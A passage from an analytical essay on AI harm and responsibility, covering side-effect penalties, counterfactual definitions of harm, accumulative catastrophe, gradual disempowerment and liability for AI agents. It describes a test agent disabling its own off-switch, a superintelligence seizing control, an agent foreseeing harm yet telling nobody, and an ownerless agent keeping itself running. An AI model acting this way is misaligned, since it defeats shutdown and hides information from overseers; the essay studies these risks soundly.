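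Researchers would learn much less about society from the records. Hu and colleagues accept that auditing one interaction at a time cannot capture harm that builds up gradually. Chatbots' effects on their users may build up this way. To detect gradual harm, researchers need to know how a person's beliefs and choices would have developed without the system, which even a perfect log of every conversation cannot show.

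The paper therefore calls for monitoring whole populations against a baseline. That would require comparison groups, which researchers already struggle to find, and could mean keeping intimate records on millions of people. Hu and colleagues respond to the objection that record-keeping would be expensive and favour large companies by arguing that lack of trust is the real obstacle for agents. They may be right about customers, but greater trust would not reduce a small developer's record-keeping costs.

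### Penalising side effects

Records help people assign responsibility after harm occurs. Researchers have also tried to make systems avoid harmful side effects, but designers cannot list every side effect in advance.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a penalty that does not need such a list. It makes an action costly if the action changes the agent's ability to reach other goals, compared with doing nothing. A robot that breaks a machine, for instance, can no longer reach any goal that requires the machine. The method is called attainable utility preservation:

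penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, and R is the reward for the main task. Qᵢ is the long-run reward the agent could earn by pursuing another goal, i, after that action. λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a warehouse robot has two other goals, moving crates and reaching the door. If it does nothing, it could still earn 10 points for the first and 8 for the second. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could earn 4 and 9. Those scores differ by 6 and 1, so the penalty is 7. This is divided by 18, the total the robot could earn after doing nothing, and multiplied by λ. If λ is 0.67, the robot loses about 0.26 points. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise a robot could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on makes nearly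 every goal easier to reach.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in tiny grid worlds where an agent had at most 20 moves. On its way to a target, the agent could, for example, get a crate permanently stuck in a corner or bump into a person. The researchers generated the other goals at random, but five of them were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it.

The simplest version of the penalty failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. If the agent waited one move, it could still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it immediately counted as only a small change. For a goal that rewards staying on, the penalty was 1, but it would have been 250 if disabling the switch had been compared with being shut down. The remedy is to simulate several later moves. The experiments looked nine moves ahead, whereas the high street took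 four years to fail.

The result also depends on the baseline with which the agent compares the world. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can be penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from disposal might rescue the vase and then throw it away. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

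But for a lending agent, doing nothing might mean not lending. The agent would then be penalized for approving loans but not for refusing them, even if the refusals ruined the street. If the bank used its old lending practice as the baseline, the new refusals would count toward the penalty. The agent's ability to reach goals is also only a proxy for what people can do, and a shopkeeper can lose her business without the bank's agent losing any options.

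Overman and Bayati have since adapted the penalty for language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). They replace the other goals with scores from several overseers and adjust the agent's caution according to its mistakes.

### Two definitions of harm

A penalty on change discourages improvements as well as damage. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead define harm as how much better off a person would have been if the system had taken a default action:

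harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

U measures how well off the person is. E is an average over what might have happened under the default action, given what did happen.

"Counterfactual Harm" gives the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but the first never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Half of the patients the second treatment kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. A system that compared only survival rates would rate the two treatments equally.

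Richens and colleagues subtract harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from a system's objective, so that the system risks harm only for a larger benefit. This still permits some harm. Forbidding all harm could lead to the paralysis that Mogensen and MacAskill describe. They tested the method on a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, built from earlier randomised trials, and measured harm against a default of giving no drug. They calculated, without changing any patient's dose, that a dose slightly lower than the one that reduced symptoms most on average would cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

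The method needs a causal model as well as data. A trial of either treatment in the example would show 50% survival without it and 80% with it. With those results, the treatment could be killing anywhere from none to 20% of all patients who would have lived without it, counted as a share of everyone treated, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues assume that the correct model is known, though they also describe how to calculate an upper limit on the harm when it isn't. For a bank's effect on a high street, researchers would have to build the model themselves.

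Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and a different action would have caused a better one. They use Halpern's modified definition of causation, so an action can be harmful even if a backup would have done the same damage.

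The two definitions can disagree about whether a doctor harmed a patient by following clinical guidelines and prescribing a drug for a mild rash. Suppose the patient's well-being would be 0.8 with the untreated rash and would normally be 1 after the drug, but a very rare allergic reaction lowers it to 0.2. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the harm is zero by Richens's definition because the doctor did so. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, with a default well-being of 0.8, the prescription harmed the patient.

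Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. If the default action were to prescribe nothing, the harm by Richens's definition would be 0.6. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a doctor with standard practice when the question is negligence. A result of zero makes sense for that question, but not for whether the drug hurt the patient.

Beckers and colleagues treat the default's flexibility as an advantage. Not tipping a waiter counts as harm in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in countries where they don't. Similarly, a refused loan harms the baker only if a shop like hers could expect to get the loan. But the bank and the baker would each choose the default that suited them, and the definition provides no way to choose between the two.

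Whether an AI system had a better choice also depends on which options the causal model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that swerves into a fence, slightly injuring its driver, Bob, to avoid a much worse crash. If the car could only swerve or do nothing, it harmed Bob but had no better choice. Bob says he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car did have a better choice. Bob and the manufacturer can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the car had a better choice.

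The paper tests its definition on examples like these rather than on a working AI system. Richens and colleagues object that the definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and takes too long to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues expect real disputes to involve few variables. That seems reasonable for disputes about a doctor or a car, but following a street of ten shops for several years needs more variables than the TrAC program could handle. Both definitions measure harm to a particular person, so neither directly covers societal harm in Smuha's sense.

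Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observers cannot work out from a system's behaviour alone how harmful it considers its own actions to be, which makes it harder to check whether the system takes harm into account. In one of their examples, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments. Two internal models fit everything observers have seen, but they would lead the AI to recommend opposite treatments for patients who also take a second drug. Testers who saw only the original patients could not predict which treatment it would recommend.

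### Damage that accumulates until something breaks

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A decisive catastrophe results from a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, weaken society over years. Eventually a shock that society could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

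A takeover by one AI system would have an obvious cause, but the causes of an accumulative collapse would be harder to identify. Investigators would see the final shock, perhaps a cyberattack on power stations, and might blame it for everything. Under the but-for test, both the shock and the accumulated weakness would be causes, because the collapse would not have happened if either had been absent. However, any single company's contribution to that weakness might not count as a cause under this test.

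Whether harm accumulates depends as much on repair as on damage. Suppose AI does 5 points of damage a year to a country's institutions, which collapse at 60 points. If reforms repair 10% of the existing damage each year, the total never rises above 50, because repair would then equal new damage. If they repair only 5%, the total passes 60 after about 18 years with the same yearly damage from AI. Nobody has measured either rate for a real country, so Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is possible but has not been shown to be likely.

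A strong objection is that societies have recovered from enormous damage. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish existential catastrophes from those that allow recovery, such as the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that each step on the way to an existential catastrophe needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI can cause severe disruption does not show that the disruption would spread, that people would fail to stop it, or that survivors could never rebuild. If a route had four steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 6%.

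The calculation covers only one route, and there may be several. Past recoveries are also limited evidence of future ones, because AI might damage the institutions that correct problems, such as courts, parliaments and the press. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is therefore most useful as a reason to measure whether these institutions still correct problems as fast as they used to. Counting every present harm from AI as a step towards extinction would make the hypothesis almost impossible to test.

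### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need them as workers and customers. Besides laws and elections, this dependence gives institutions a reason to keep people reasonably content. If AI can do most of this work more cheaply, that reason weakens.

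The process could reinforce itself. A company that replaced its staff with AI would have more money to lobby for favourable laws, and a government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to resist. Each decision might make sense for the organisation that made it, much as each employer in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example gained by adopting the shared algorithm, even though both were worse off once both used it.

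Critics can reply that people would still have votes and property. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may still be able to replace the systems or take the decisions back. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic way of regaining influence. Kulveit and colleagues plausibly explain how human influence could weaken, but the claim that this would be permanent is much stronger and has less support.

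Countries that get most of their revenue from oil are a partial comparison, since their governments need less tax from citizens. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, while Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Norway already had strong democratic institutions, which suggests that the order of events matters and that existing rights can survive a loss of economic bargaining power. But the Norwegian state still needed Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army, so this comparison can't show what would happen if it needed hardly anyone.

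Another objection is that obedient AI systems could help people notice the problem and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country might understand the danger and still hand decisions to AI because its rivals had done so. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether companies and countries can agree to limit such delegation and check that others comply.

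It would be very hard to prove afterwards that any one organisation had caused this loss of influence. Suppose 10,000 companies each replaced their staff with AI. Public influence would have declined just as much if any one of them had refused. Blaming the companies one by one would miss the cause, as it did with the landlords who used RealPage. This time, there might also be no market without AI to compare against.

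### Whether a superintelligence could trace what people cannot

A far more capable system might seem to solve the causal connection problem. Fly (2025), in *The Ethical Event Horizon*, argues that a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, could trace causes back through decades and project effects across generations. People can hold only about four items in working memory, so they tend to see the nearest causes and the most obvious effects. Fly suggests that human moral rules are simplifications that make up for this limit.

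Fly's main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless someone diverts it towards one. A person sees a mechanical failure, which a superintelligence might trace through maintenance schedules, budget decisions and the organisation's culture. But human accident investigators already look for such causes, using records, computers and months of work. The limits of one person's memory are therefore weak evidence about what organised groups can discover. Fly accepts that institutions go beyond individual limits, though he thinks they must also simplify. He also admits that his predictions about superintelligence are speculative and hard to verify.

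Greater intelligence would not supply missing data. If only the survival rates from a drug trial remain, even a superintelligence could not work out which patients would have lived without the drug. It could design a better study or build a better model of the body, but it would have to collect new evidence to do so. That evidence may no longer exist for a street that failed ten years ago.

Some effects also depend on details too small to measure. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would add only about 20 days of useful forecasting, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Effects such as which couples meet and which children are born probably depend on details this small. Friederich would call the causal links behind them sensitive.

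Predictions can also change what they predict, as the bank's default forecasts did. If the bank announced that a high street would fail in four years, landlords might sell and customers might leave, causing it to fail in two. A superintelligence could try to account for this effect, but its forecast might then be accurate partly because it helped cause the failure.

Fly's claim is much more plausible for effects that do not depend on small details, such as the shop closures caused by a rule that refuses credit to nearly every small shop. A system with access to loan records, rents and sales might predict those closures years before any official noticed them. It could also compare thousands of towns and recommend where the bank should test a different rule. That would be a large improvement, although well short of seeing all the consequences of an action.

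### Who would answer for what it foresaw

Better prediction would make more harm foreseeable. Today, the bank might excuse itself by saying that nobody could have known its lending rule would ruin particular towns. If a cheap and reliable forecast were available, a bank that chose not to run it would look as careless as a developer who skipped safety tests. Responsibility would fall mainly on those who could obtain the forecast and change the rule, so it would grow fastest for large companies with the best systems, while a shopkeeper who could not see the forecast would have no new duty.

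Knowing more about consequences does not settle how to weigh them. A forecast might show that a lending rule would close 200 shops and make mortgages slightly cheaper for a million households. Someone would still have to decide whether the cheaper mortgages justified the closures, and would be responsible for that decision. Fly leaves open whether a system that processed more information would also have better ethical judgement, and suggests that some moral understanding may depend on human experience, such as being vulnerable to suffering.

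People may also be unable to check a forecast before acting on it. If a system predicted that a rule would ruin 40 towns in 20 years, the bank could not wait to see whether the prediction was right. It could check how often the system's one-year predictions had come true, but a good short-term record doesn't guarantee good long-term forecasts. A bank that ignored the warning might be reckless or merely sceptical, depending on that record and the cost of changing the rule.

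An agent might also predict a harm, tell nobody and go ahead. The agent itself could be responsible under Beckers's definition, because it believed another action would have made the harm less likely. Bellot and colleagues' result means an investigator could not establish that belief from the agent's behaviour alone. Companies would have to keep the forecasts an agent made before it acted, and those records would also show whether any employee had read the warnings.

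Holding the agent responsible achieves little if it cannot pay compensation or be made to change. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person to sue. They point to maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship when its owner is out of reach and a court sell the ship to pay the claim. Courts could similarly seize an agent's money or shut down its software without deciding whether it is conscious or deserves blame.

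Holding an AI agent itself liable could work if the agent has no owner and enough money, and the victim can be identified. If the agent has an owner, the owner could use this arrangement to avoid paying. A bank could put its lending agent in charge of a small account, name the agent as the responsible party, and keep the profits elsewhere. Seizing a ship usually takes a valuable asset from its owner, but seizing one copy of an agent may cost the owner almost nothing because software can be copied. The bank should therefore remain liable for an agent it deploys, whatever the agent's legal status.
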